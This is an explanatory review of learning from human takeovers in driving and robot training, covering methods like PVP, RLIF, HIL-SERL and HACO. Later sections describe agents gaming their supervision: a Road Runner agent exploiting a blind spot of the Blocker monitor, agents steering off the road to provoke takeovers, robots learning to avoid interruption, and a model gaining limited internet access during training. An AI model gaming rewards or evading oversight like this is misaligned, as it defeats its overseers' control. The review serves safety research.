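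In experiments with the racing game Super Tux Kart, a clone kept falling off a floating track however many laps the human expert recorded, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, at one lap of data per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned Mario got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the data had no example of what to do next to one. That expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, and it could answer any number of queries.

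### Letting the person decide when to step in

People find such queries much harder to answer. To label a moving car's situations as they arise, a person has to turn a steering wheel that doesn't control the car. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argued that this can make driving less safe and is likely to spoil the labels, since the car seems to respond late to the person's steering. In their version, the person watches and takes full control whenever they judge it necessary, an arrangement called human-gated. The method adds the person's actions during those stretches to the dataset and retrains the agent by imitation, as before. It also learns a threshold on the agent's uncertainty to predict where the finished policy will perform well. In tests with a simulated and a real car, HG-DAgger outperformed DAgger and behavioural cloning.

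HG-DAgger does not use the steps that the agent drove acceptably on its own. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020) presents Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), which keeps those steps but gives more weight to the ones where the person took over. For example, if the person drove 100 steps out of 1,000, drawing half of every training batch from those 100 makes each of them count nine times as much as a step the agent drove. The reasoning is that people tend to step in at the hardest moments, which are rare and would otherwise be outweighed by the many easy steps.

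Peng and colleagues point out that IWR, an imitation method, raises the probability of the person's action but does not train the agent against the action they overruled. They also note that it fits each step separately, so when the person takes over at the kerb, the agent learns nothing about the decisions that brought it there.

### Turning a takeover into action values

Peng and colleagues' own method, Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), which they first presented in 2023, borrows the machinery of reinforcement learning to fill both gaps but uses no reward. During training, two drivers share the car. The agent proposes an action $a_n$, and the action that the simulator carries out comes from a mixed behaviour policy:

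$$\pi_b(a \mid s) = \big(1 - I(s,a_n)\big)\,\delta(a - a_n) + I(s,a_n)\,\pi_h(a \mid s)$$

$I$ is 1 while the person holds the takeover button and 0 otherwise. When $I$ is 0, $\delta$ puts all the probability on the agent's proposed action, $a_n$. When $I$ is 1, the action comes from the person's policy, $\pi_h$. During a takeover, both $a_n$ and the person's action, $a_h$, go into the human buffer, which is separate from the buffer of unaided steps.

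Two errors then drive the learning. The first applies only to steps from the human buffer:

$$J^{PV} = \big(Q(s,a_h) - 1\big)^2 + \big(Q(s,a_n) + 1\big)^2$$

Reducing it moves the value of the person's action towards +1 and the value of the rejected one towards −1. These numbers are "proxy" values because they don't estimate any real reward. The second error applies to steps from both buffers and is the usual update with the reward deleted:

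$$J^{TD} = \big(Q(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big)^2$$

Suppose the car is drifting towards the kerb, and the agent proposes to go straight on but the person steers left. Steering left then has a target of +1 and going straight a target of −1. One step earlier, the agent was driving unaided, so its action has no label from the person. The target for that action is the discount factor times the best value available in the next situation, which with $\gamma = 0.99$ is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. Two steps earlier the target is 0.98, ten steps earlier 0.90, and a hundred steps earlier 0.37. An earlier action therefore gains value if it leads to a situation where the agent has learned what the person would do.

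These figures apply once the agent has learned to steer left. The driving experiments used the algorithm TD3, which cannot search every possible steering angle for the maximum value, so it uses the value of the policy's current choice instead. While the policy still chooses to go straight, the target for the earlier step can be as low as −0.99. Disapproval therefore spreads backwards first, and approval replaces it later.

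Giving the person's actions a reward of +1 and the rejected ones −1 doesn't work with the ordinary update, which requires the situation that followed each action, because the simulator never carried out the rejected actions. Rewarding only the person's actions failed completely in a preliminary experiment, since it gives the agent an incentive to make the person take over.

PVP also draws equal numbers of steps from the two buffers for each training batch. Before this change, the car sometimes failed to pull away at the start of a drive, even though the person had shown it how several times. Pulling away takes only a moment, so very few steps in the combined data showed it.

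Real people supervised every training run. In the driving simulator MetaDrive, where they took over with a keyboard, the PVP agent reached its destination in 85.7% of drives on unfamiliar test roads after 40,000 training steps, 14,600 of them under human control. The best reinforcement-learning algorithm in the comparison, which used a programmed reward, reached 82% after a million steps. Human driving data was much less effective without the interaction. A person who completed 97% of their own drives recorded 30,000 steps, about twice the number under human control in PVP's training, but an agent trained on them by behavioural cloning succeeded in 7.3% of drives.

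The table compares PVP with three other ways to learn from takeovers, including HACO, an earlier method from the same research group. CARLA is a second driving simulator. The last three columns show how the people who did the training scored each method out of 5.

| Method | Human steps / all steps, MetaDrive | Success, MetaDrive | Success, CARLA | Agent did as intended | Agent could do the task | Freedom from stress |
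|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 / 51,000 | 4.5% | 47% | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| IWR | 35,800 / 45,000 | 46.5% | 60% | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| HACO | 19,200 / 40,000 | 13.9% | 40% | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| PVP | 14,600 / 40,000 | 85.7% | 73% | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.7 |

Peng and colleagues scored each training run by its best checkpoint, which inflates the results for every method in the table. They also repeated the rival methods fewer times than the standard algorithms, because a person had to be present for every run, and they report no spread for those rival methods. PVP's lead of 39 percentage points over IWR in MetaDrive is unlikely to be luck. Its lead of 13 points in CARLA is less certain, since its own results there had a standard deviation of 8. PVP and IWR scored almost the same on stress.

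Removing parts of PVP shows which ones it depends on. Without the update that carries values to earlier steps, success in MetaDrive fell from 85.7% to 22%. In CARLA, success fell from 73% to 33% when the buffers were mixed instead of sampled equally, and it fell by the same amount when the agent's own steps were discarded. Adding the simulator's programmed reward did not help in either simulator. The largest drop in CARLA came from using a policy with some randomness in its actions, which helps an agent explore. Success fell to 20%, the number of human steps nearly doubled, and the supervisors reported that the car swerved so much that they couldn't react in time.

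PVP assigns +1 to whatever the person does. Peng and colleagues state that the method assumes a person who can do the task and always demonstrates a desirable action.

### Treating the takeover as a penalty

A safety driver may have to brake hard to avoid a collision, but the car should learn to slow down earlier instead of copying the late braking. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to argue that noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. Its method, Reinforcement Learning from Intervention Feedback, therefore learns from the decision to step in. The agent's last action before a takeover gets a reward of −1, every other step gets 0, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm looks for the policy with the largest total reward.

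In the braking example, the action just before the driver stepped in has a value of −1. With a discount of 0.99, staying at full speed ten steps earlier is worth about −0.90 if a takeover is certain to follow. Slowing down at that point avoids the takeover and is worth 0, so the agent learns to slow down early without being shown how. The person's actions still go into the replay buffer as examples of what can happen, but the agent isn't trained to copy them. PVP, by contrast, would have assigned the person's emergency stop a value of +1.

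RLIF replaces the assumption of a good driver with an assumption about timing, namely that the person is more likely to step in when the agent's action is bad. Luo, Dong and colleagues turned this into a simulated supervisor with two separate parts: a policy $\pi^{exp}$ for acting, which may be poor, and a value estimate $Q^{ref}$ for judging. The supervisor takes over with a probability of about 95% when

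$$Q^{ref}\big(s, \pi^{exp}(s)\big) > Q^{ref}\big(s, \pi(s)\big) + \delta$$

and with a probability of about 5% otherwise. In words, it steps in when it judges its own action to be better than the agent's by more than a margin $\delta$.

In simulated tests, agents trained with RLIF often did far better than their supervisors. Scores were scaled so that a reference expert scored 100. When the supervisor scored about 20 at making a two-legged robot walk, the RLIF agent scored 103 and the HG-DAgger agent scored 12. For a one-legged hopping robot, a supervisor at about 15 led to scores of 108 with RLIF and 25 with HG-DAgger. In the hardest task, in which a robotic hand turns a pen, the supervisor scored about 10, the RLIF agent 64 and the HG-DAgger agent 29. The gap between the two methods narrowed when the supervisor was strong, and one variant of HG-DAgger scored slightly higher than RLIF in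 the walking task.

These supervisors did the task poorly but were good at judging when to step in. When the researchers had them step in at random moments, the walking agent with the poorest supervisor scored only 19. Results also got worse when the researchers made $Q^{ref}$ less accurate. The simulations therefore support RLIF specifically for people who can't do the task well but can tell when it is going wrong.

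Luo, Dong and colleagues also derived a limit on how far RLIF can fall short of the best possible policy:

$$V^* - V^{\tilde\pi} \le \min\{V^* - V^{ref},\; V^* - V^{exp}\} + \frac{\delta\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

$V^*$ is the value of the best policy, $V^{\tilde\pi}$ is the value of the learned policy, and $\epsilon$ measures how often the learned policy departs from the supervisor's. Apart from the last term, the agent's shortfall is no larger than that of the better of the person's acting and the person's judging. The corresponding limit for DAgger depends only on how well the person acts. Both limits describe the worst case, so comparing them doesn't prove that RLIF does better on any given task. The model also assumes that the supervisor compares the agent's action with its own, so an agent that copied the supervisor exactly would rarely trigger a takeover. A drop in takeovers therefore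 doesn't prove that the agent outperforms the supervisor.

A human operator then supervised a real robot arm using a 3D mouse (a knob that moves the arm in every direction). The arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with 1.5 mm of tolerance, and succeeded every time after six rounds totaling 20 minutes. It also learned to unfold a cloth, and succeeded 95% of the time after seven rounds.

### Takeovers on real robots

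Tasks on a real robot usually have a clear test of success, such as whether a memory card is in its slot. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, which uses that test as the reward, so takeovers no longer have to supply one. Instead, they help the robot succeed often enough to learn.

Training starts with the success detector. An operator steers the robot through the task about ten times, which takes around five minutes and yields about 200 camera images of success and 1,000 of failure. A neural network learns to tell them apart, usually with more than 95% accuracy. From then on, the robot receives a reward only when the network detects success, and a small penalty for needless gripper movements. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a demonstration buffer.

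After that the robot practises, and the operator takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or is about to reach a position it can't recover from. The takeover steps go into both the demonstration buffer and the buffer of the robot's own experience, while the robot's unaided steps go only into its own buffer. Each training batch draws half its steps from each buffer, so a few corrections can still strongly influence learning after hours of practice.

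Luo, Xu and colleagues warn operators against long takeovers that end in success, especially early in training, because these takeovers make the action values too high and the training unstable. Suppose the robot fumbles a memory card, and the operator takes over and inserts it. The detector reports a success, and the update passes the value of that success back through the operator's steps to the fumble, even though the robot could not have finished the task from there. The robot improved faster when the operator made a specific correction and then let it keep exploring.

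The researchers compared HIL-SERL with imitation learning on twelve tasks. For ten of them, the imitation method was HG-DAgger, with as many practice attempts as HIL-SERL and a similar number of takeovers. Takeovers are impractical in the other two tasks, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower and flipping an object in a pan, so the researchers used behavior cloning instead, with 50 demonstrations for the Jenga task and 200 for the pan task. HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test attempts at each task.

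| Task | HIL-SERL training (hours) | Success of imitation | Seconds per attempt, imitation | Seconds per attempt, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Fit a solid-state drive | 1 | 79% | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 2.5 | 26% | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Clip a cable in place | 1.25 | 95% | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Shelf, first side panel | 2 | 77% | 6.5 | 2.7 |
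| Shelf, second side panel | 1.75 | 79% | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| Shelf, top panel | 1 | 35% | 8.9 | 2.4 |
| Fit a car dashboard (two arms) | 2 | 41% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Hand over an object (two arms) | 2.5 | 79% | 16.1 | 13.6 |
| Fit a timing belt (two arms) | 6 | 2% | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Whip out a Jenga block | 1.25 | 8% | not given | not given |
| Flip an object in a pan | 1 | 46% | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Average | | 49.7% | 9.6 | 5.4 |

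A method that succeeds a hundred times in a row could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3%, but the gap between HIL-SERL and imitation is far larger than that. HIL-SERL finishes tasks faster because its discount factor makes an early success worth more than a late one, while imitation doesn't reward being faster than the person being copied. However, the methods differ in more than how they use takeovers, because HIL-SERL also had the detector's label for every attempt.

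To find out how much the corrections contributed, Luo, Xu and colleagues trained the robot without them on three of the tasks, using 200 demonstrations instead of about 20. Success fell to 48% for the memory card and to zero for the dashboard, but stayed at 100% for the pan. Without demonstrations or corrections, the robot never succeeded at any task. Corrections seem to matter most when the robot has to keep adjusting to what it sees, such as when it lines up several pins with their holes. Flipping an object in the pan is mostly one well-timed movement, which practice alone can refine. The Jenga result isn't evidence about takeovers, because that robot learned from 30 demonstrations and its own practice.

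### The 2026 successors, and HIL-SERL in other hands

A robot rewarded only for success takes a long time to learn that the early steps of a task have any value. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by getting more out of each correction. It trains a second learner, mainly on stretches in which a person brought the task to success. This learner suggests a reference action for each situation and estimates its value, which serves as a floor for the robot's own estimate of the same action. If the reference value is 0.6, training raises an estimate of 0.4 but leaves an estimate of 0.8 unchanged. When the person takes over, training also pushes the values of up to ten preceding actions below that of the reference action.

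The other part of ReF-HIL is a "fence" around human-like actions. A network learns which actions are close to those that people have taken in similar situations. Inside the fence, the robot simply looks for the highest value and pays no penalty for differing from the person. Outside it, the value of an action $a$ is

$$Q(s,a) = B(s) - \big(c + \lVert a - a_{ref} \rVert^2\big)$$

where $B(s)$ is the value of the reference action $a_{ref}$ and $c$ is a small constant. If $B(s)$ is 0.5 and $c$ is 0.05, an action at a distance of 0.3 gets 0.5 − (0.05 + 0.09) = 0.36. No action outside the fence can therefore look better than the reference, and the further out an action is, the harder the formula pulls it back.

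In five tasks on a real robot arm, ReF-HIL needed 18 to 63 minutes of practice to reach 90% success. The hardest task was routing two branches of a cable into their slots. Final success on this task fell from 95% to 47% without the value floor and the lowered values after takeovers, and by 18 points without the fence, which keeps the robot close to human actions. But in gear assembly, removing the fence raised success from 95% to 100% and made the robot much faster, so this constraint can also make a robot perform worse.

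Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, begin with a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They leave this model unchanged and train a small policy to adjust its proposals. Their argument is that human corrections are more consistent in some respects than in others. In a phone-charging task, the corrections varied about three times as much for the least consistent joint of the robot's arm as for the most consistent one. BEE therefore learns to predict both the correction a person would make and how much it would vary in each dimension of the action. It then limits the policy's distance from the predicted human action:

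$$\rho = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{(a_i - \hat a_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2} \le \varepsilon$$

$D$ is the number of dimensions, $\hat a_i$ the predicted human action in dimension $i$, and $\sigma_i$ its predicted spread. If two joints are each 0.2 away from the prediction, one with a spread of 0.1 adds 4 to the sum and one with a spread of 0.3 adds 0.44. The policy therefore has to follow the person closely at the first joint but can look for a better action at the second.

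BEE averaged 91.2% success across three real tasks and one simulated task, compared with 38.8% for the pretrained model alone and 57.5% for the best competing method built on the same model. BEE used 20 episodes of human corrections and 25 to 70 episodes of practice per task. The average combines different measures of success, because phone charging and one other task count only the final, delicate phase. The pretrained model had already learned from 200 to 900 demonstrations of each task, and it succeeded at phone charging 90% of the time without BEE.

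Both papers also reran HIL-SERL, and in neither did it come anywhere near 100%. These are the success rates that Luo, Wang and colleagues report, with the same 20 demonstrations for every method:

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | ReF-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 86.7% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Unscrew a bottle cap | 76.7% | 1.7% | 100% |
| Assemble gears | 38.3% | 6.7% | 95% |
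| Pick up and insert a plug | 5% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Route a two-branch cable | 5% | 0% | 95% |

HIL-SERL did worse than HG-DAgger on all five tasks, the reverse of the original result. Training time might explain this. ReF-HIL was close to its final level within about an hour, while HIL-SERL originally took one to six hours, so HIL-SERL may have needed longer if Luo, Wang and colleagues stopped all the methods at a similar point. They also had to adapt HIL-SERL's published code to a different robot, and researchers usually know how to tune their own method better than someone else's. Task length can't explain the result, because the longest task allowed 20 seconds per attempt, similar to the tasks HIL-SERL had mastered. Each figure comes from 60 test attempts by one finished policy, so it is unclear how much a second training run would have differed.

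In the rerun by Zhao and colleagues, HIL-SERL scored zero on both tasks they tried, and the operator had to hold the controls more than 90% of the time. They explain that HIL-SERL trains its policy from scratch, and a few dozen episodes are far too few for that when each task involves up to a minute of continuous movement. BEE's policy only had to adjust a model that could already do part of the work. DAgger also started from that model in the phone-charging task, but imitating the operator's corrections lowered its success rate from 90% to 63%.

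## Does a person in the loop make training safer?

A supervisor who takes the wheel in time prevents a crash during training, but this doesn't ensure that the agent will have few accidents afterwards. Even if the supervisor catches every mistake, the agent may still crash as soon as it drives unsupervised.

### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) aimed to train an agent that never takes a catastrophic action during training. The person in charge decides which actions are catastrophic, meaning unacceptable under any circumstances. For example, an agent learning to drive may go too slowly, but it must not hit a pedestrian. Ordinary reinforcement learning can't meet this goal, because the agent learns that an action is bad by trying it or something similar.

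In their scheme, HIRL (Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning), a person sees each action the agent proposes before the game carries it out. If the action is catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty in place of the game's reward. The computer records every proposed action and whether the person blocked it. After a few hours, a neural network called the Blocker learns from this record to imitate the person's decisions, then permanently replaces the person. The researchers set the Blocker's threshold low so that it would miss as few catastrophic actions as possible, though it also blocked some harmless ones.

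Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose events to count as catastrophes. In Pong, the agent's paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it must not lose a life on the first level, which mostly means staying away from the Coyote. A person can avert all of these at the last moment without being good at the game. Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to prevent, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier. Driving has some catastrophes that a person can avert at the last moment and others that must be prevented much earlier.

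Two of the researchers watched the agents themselves for about 4.5 hours per game, with the game slowed down. The Blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. Agents without any oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With HIRL, agents caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell by a factor of 50, from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000. But deep reinforcement learning needs many frames, and at the lower rate, 16 million frames would still include 1,600 deaths.

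Penalties alone did not prevent every catastrophe. Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that had a human blocker at the start and afterwards received only a penalty for each catastrophe. In Pong, the penalty was larger than any score the agent could earn, yet the agent never completely stopped entering the forbidden zone. The cause seems to be catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it learns new things. An agent that has avoided the zone for a long time gradually forgets the penalty and has to re-enter the zone to relearn it. To check this, the researchers counted how often an experienced Pong agent, still under the Blocker, attempted a catastrophe. It made about 12 attempts per thousand games while it was still learning and 3 per thousand after they switched learning off. The attempts stopped when they also removed the randomness from its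 choices, but removing only the randomness did not help.

The safety that HIRL achieved therefore depended on both the agent and the Blocker. Without the Blocker, the Pong agent would have had a catastrophe about once every hundred games, even after mastering the game.

The Blocker also has to work even when the agent can earn more reward by getting past it. In Road Runner, an agent can score more by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level than by struggling through the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented this until about 16 million frames into training, when deaths rose to almost the level of an agent with no oversight. The agent had found a spot at the top of the screen where it could wait for the Coyote, and the Blocker apparently did not recognise the danger there because the scene looked unlike its training images. The agent found this spot through trial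 and error rather than cunning. Trial and error keeps producing unusual situations, and when the Blocker misses one that earns more reward, reinforcement learning makes it more frequent.

Mistakes in the human labels were partly to blame. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the set of 20,000 frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. In Pong, where the forbidden zone is easy to recognise, the Blocker stopped every attempt to enter it, even by an agent that had previously earned rewards for doing so.

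Saunders and colleagues were pessimistic about harder tasks because of the human time involved. They estimated it with a simple formula:

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

$C$ is the time a person has to spend watching, $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time per observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and $\rho$ is the number of observations per catastrophic example. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 120 examples and 166 observations per example, which comes to about 4.4 hours. But $\rho$ was that low only because the agent was a beginner and kept trying to enter the zone. Once it had learned to stay out, $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. If the agent had avoided the zone this well from the start, collecting the 120 examples needed to teach the Blocker one very simple rule would have taken 110 days of watching around the clock,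 or about 330 eight-hour shifts.

For Montezuma's Revenge, a game of many rooms with ledges to fall off, Saunders and colleagues estimated that the labelling would take a year or more, since an agent might need 100 million frames just to reach all the ledges. Labelling also gets slower as the agent improves. They suggested using agents that look for catastrophes early on, or calling the person back only when the agent nears unfamiliar territory. *UniIntervene++* (2026) develops the idea of an automated supervisor for real robots. A learned agent decides when to take over, what to do, and when to return control, with a person available as a backup. Unlike the Blocker, which Saunders and colleagues trained only once, this supervisor keeps learning alongside the policy it supervises.

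### HACO: charging the agent for takeovers

An alternative to replacing the person is to train the agent to need them less. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, did this with HACO, a predecessor of PVP that also learns from takeovers without a programmed reward. The policy is trained to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(s,a) + \mathcal{H}(\pi) - Q^{int}(s,a)\,\big]$$

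$Q$ is a proxy value that reflects what the person seems to want. On every takeover step, HACO's training reduces $Q(s,a_n) - Q(s,a_h)$, the value of the agent's rejected action minus the value of the person's action. This only pushes the two values apart, whereas PVP sets fixed targets of +1 and −1. The usual update, without a reward, then carries these values back to earlier steps. The term $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ measures how random the policy's choices are and encourages the agent to try whatever the person permits.

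$Q^{int}$ is the total cost of the takeovers that the agent can expect after an action, with later ones discounted. Only the first step of each takeover has a cost:

$$C(s,a_n) = 1 - \frac{a_n^{\top} a_h}{\lVert a_n\rVert\,\lVert a_h\rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two actions, so the cost of a takeover is 0 if the agent's and the person's actions point the same way and 2 if they are opposites. Suppose an action consists of two numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration. The agent proposes steering 0.6 to the right with an acceleration of 0.8, and the person takes over and steers 0.6 to the left with the same acceleration. The cosine is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, so the cost is 1 − 0.28 = 0.72.

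Li and colleagues also proved a limit on how dangerous training can be. It depends on two assumptions about the person, which have to hold in every situation. The person's own action is unsafe with a probability of at most $\epsilon$, and the person lets an unsafe action by the agent through with a probability of at most $\kappa$. Then

$$V_{\pi_b} \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big[\epsilon + \kappa + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon^2}{1-\gamma}K'\Big]$$

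where $V_{\pi_b}$ is the expected number of unsafe steps while the two share control, discounted like a reward, and $K'$ measures how wide a range of actions the person tolerates. If both error rates are 0.001, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $K'$ is 1, the limit is about 0.21.

The published proof contains a slip, because its steps lead to $\epsilon$ rather than $\epsilon^2$ in the last term. This would raise the limit in this example to about 10. The theorem is still true because its assumptions imply a simpler limit. A step under shared control can be unsafe only if the person acts unsafely or lets the agent act unsafely. The risk at each step is therefore at most $\epsilon + \kappa$, and the discounted total is at most $(\epsilon + \kappa)/(1-\gamma)$, or 0.2 here.

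The result means that supervised training is as safe as the supervisor. The condition "in every situation" is hard to meet. When a car is already sliding towards a wall, no action may be safe, and then $\epsilon$ is close to 1 however good the driver is. A small $\kappa$ also requires a supervisor who never looks away and reacts at once.

In the experiments, the person sat at a steering wheel with pedals and pressed a paddle to take over from the agent. Li and colleagues trained the agent on 50 scenes in the MetaDrive simulator, with other traffic and obstacles on the road, and tested it alone on 50 new scenes. Training lasted 30,000 steps, or about 50 minutes, and the person drove for 8,316 of those steps. The agent then reached its destination in 83% of test drives. SAC (soft actor-critic), a standard learning algorithm, reached 82% after a million steps, with a programmed reward that included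 a penalty for crashes.

The supervisor had to step in often for HACO to do this well. With less frequent but longer interventions, the success rate dropped to 40%, although Li and colleagues tried this in only one run.

### How much of the gain is due to the supervisor?

HACO had an average of 30 crashes over its whole training, and SAC had about 2,760. Li and colleagues present this as a hundredfold improvement in safety, or "two orders of magnitude". But SAC trained for 33 times as many steps, so it had more chances to crash. The table therefore gives crashes per thousand training steps, calculated from the totals in the HACO paper and in the PVP paper by Peng and colleagues. The last two columns describe the trained agents driving alone on new roads. CPO and the methods with "Lagrangian" in their names are reinforcement-learning algorithms designed to keep crashes below a set limit.

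| Method | Paper | Crashes / training steps | Crashes per 1,000 steps | Crashes per test drive | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | HACO | 30 / 30,000 | 1.0 | 0.79 | 83% |
| HG-DAgger | HACO | 38 / 50,000 | 0.8 | 2.38 | 4% |
| IWR | HACO | 77 / 50,000 | 1.5 | 3.39 | 64% |
| SAC | HACO | 2,760 / 1,000,000 | 2.8 | 0.73 | 82% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | HACO | 1,840 / 1,000,000 | 1.8 | 0.72 | 73% |
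| PPO | HACO | 24,340 / 1,000,000 | 24.3 | 3.41 | 69% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | HACO | 11,640 / 1,000,000 | 11.6 | 1.18 | 51% |
| CPO | HACO | 4,360 / 1,000,000 | 4.4 | 1.71 | 21% |
| PVP | PVP | 77 / 40,000 | 1.9 | 0.90 | 86% |
| HACO, run again | PVP | 130 / 40,000 | 3.3 | 1.65 | 14% |
| HG-DAgger | PVP | 56 / 51,000 | 1.1 | 1.98 | 4.5% |
| IWR | PVP | 52 / 45,000 | 1.2 | 1.46 | 46.5% |
| TD3 | PVP | 1,740 / 1,000,000 | 1.7 | 0.47 | 70% |
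| A person driving alone | PVP | 39 / 30,000 | 1.3 | 0.39 | 97% |

SAC had 92 times as many crashes as HACO in total, because it took 33 times as many steps and crashed 2.8 times as often per step. Most of HACO's advantage therefore came from needing fewer steps. PVP's advantage over TD3 came entirely from needing fewer steps, since TD3's crash rate was slightly lower. The factor of 2.8 is also uncertain, because when Peng and colleagues ran HACO again, its crash rate was higher than SAC's. Their supervisors used a keyboard instead of a steering wheel, which may have made rescues harder, and the agent learned much less.

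These rates probably understate how many crashes per step the supervisor prevented. SAC and TD3 drove for a million steps, so their averages include a long period after they had become competent, while HACO's and PVP's averages come almost entirely from beginners. The right comparison is with the first 30,000 or 40,000 steps of SAC and TD3, when they must have crashed more often than their million-step averages if they improved at all. The totals don't show how much more often.

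Supervision is better judged against the row for a person driving alone, who had 1.3 crashes per thousand steps. Shared control had 1.0 in HACO and 1.9 in PVP. So a supervised agent learning from scratch was roughly as safe as an experienced driver in the same simulator, as the theorem suggests. These training runs therefore could not have been much safer with the same people in charge.

Learning in fewer steps still makes training safer. Someone who has to train a car on real roads cares about the total number of crashes, and 30 is far better than 2,760. But any method that learns faster has this benefit, whether or not a person is present to prevent accidents.

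The finished agents were no safer. HACO's agent crashed 0.79 times per test drive and SAC's 0.73 times. PVP's agent reached its destination more often than TD3's but crashed nearly twice as often. HACO matched SAC without receiving a signal for crashes, whereas SAC was penalised for each one. HACO did better in a smaller test in the CARLA simulator. After 8,000 steps it had 12 safety violations on average, compared with 81 for PPO after 500,000 steps, and both reached their destinations in 35% of drives. Some of HACO's caution comes from its supervisors, who tended to rescue the car by slowing it down, so the finished agent also drove slowly.

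### Agents that exploit their supervisor

HACO's penalty for takeovers was essential. When Li and colleagues removed it, the agent learned to drive straight for the edge of the road, and in tests without a supervisor it never reached a destination. This happened because training gives a high value to the person's steering at the edge, and the update passes that value back to the actions that brought the car there. Drifting off the road therefore gets a high value if it reliably prompts a good driver to take over.

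PVP's failed trial of a +1 reward for each step under human control had the same flaw. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent would earn a discounted return of 100 from a takeover that never ends, but 0 from driving perfectly without help.

Replacing the cosine formula with a flat penalty of 1 for every takeover failed in a different way. HACO's agent never moved from its starting point. Li and colleagues blame the delay between a mistake and the person's response. By the time the person takes over, the agent may already be steering back towards the road, so the penalty falls on the correction. After enough of these, every action looks risky to the agent. The cosine formula avoids much of this because a correction resembles what the person does and so receives only a small penalty. The agents in *RLIF* did learn from a flat penalty of −1, but most of their supervisors were programs that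 compared actions at each step with no reaction time.

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong analysed a related problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). Their example is a warehouse robot that gets more reward for fetching boxes from outside than for sorting boxes inside. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and carries it in. If the lost reward counts against going outside, the robot learns to stay indoors even on dry days, which nobody intended. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it ends up with the policy that would be best without interruptions. Such an agent has no reason to avoid or seek interruption.

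Whether an agent is safely interruptible depends on its learning algorithm. Suppose sorting indoors is worth 0.6 to a robot, and a trip outside is worth 0.9 if nobody interrupts it and nothing if somebody does. It rains half the time, and a person interrupts the trip whenever it rains. Sarsa updates its estimates using the action that came next, even if a person forced that action on the robot, so it values a trip at 0.45 and stays inside. Q-learning updates using the best action available next, regardless of what happened, so it still values a trip at 0.9. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible as long as the interruptions leave it enough chances to explore. Sarsa is not, but a small change to its update rule makes it so.

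HACO's agent does not share this indifference, even though HACO updates its values from what the agent itself would do next. The theory assumes that the reward has nothing to do with the interruptions, as with the robot, which is rewarded for boxes. HACO's agent has no reward except what it learns from takeovers, and the agent's reward in PVP's failed trial depended only on takeovers. No update rule can make an agent indifferent to takeovers if they are the source of all value.

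Indifference to takeovers would also be the wrong goal for a driving lesson, because a pupil who ignored every correction would keep making the same mistakes and the instructor could never leave the car. Penalising takeovers makes sense there, but penalising emergency stops is more dangerous because it favours anything that makes stops less frequent, including misbehaviour that the supervisor doesn't notice. Saunders and colleagues penalised their Road Runner agent for blocked actions, but that penalty didn't apply to deaths the Blocker failed to prevent.

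### Supervising large training runs

One person can watch one car, but it is hard to watch many at once. HACO's car took about ten steps a second, so a thousand such cars would take 10,000 steps a second. Saunders and colleagues assumed that a person needs at least 0.1 seconds to judge an action. At that speed, a thousand people would have to watch without a pause. Language-model agents are even harder to supervise, since a single action may be a piece of code that takes minutes to read.

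In September 2026, OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet during training. Training resumed on October 1 after an 11-day pause, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration for now. A person would then decide whether a whole run may continue, rather than approve its individual steps.

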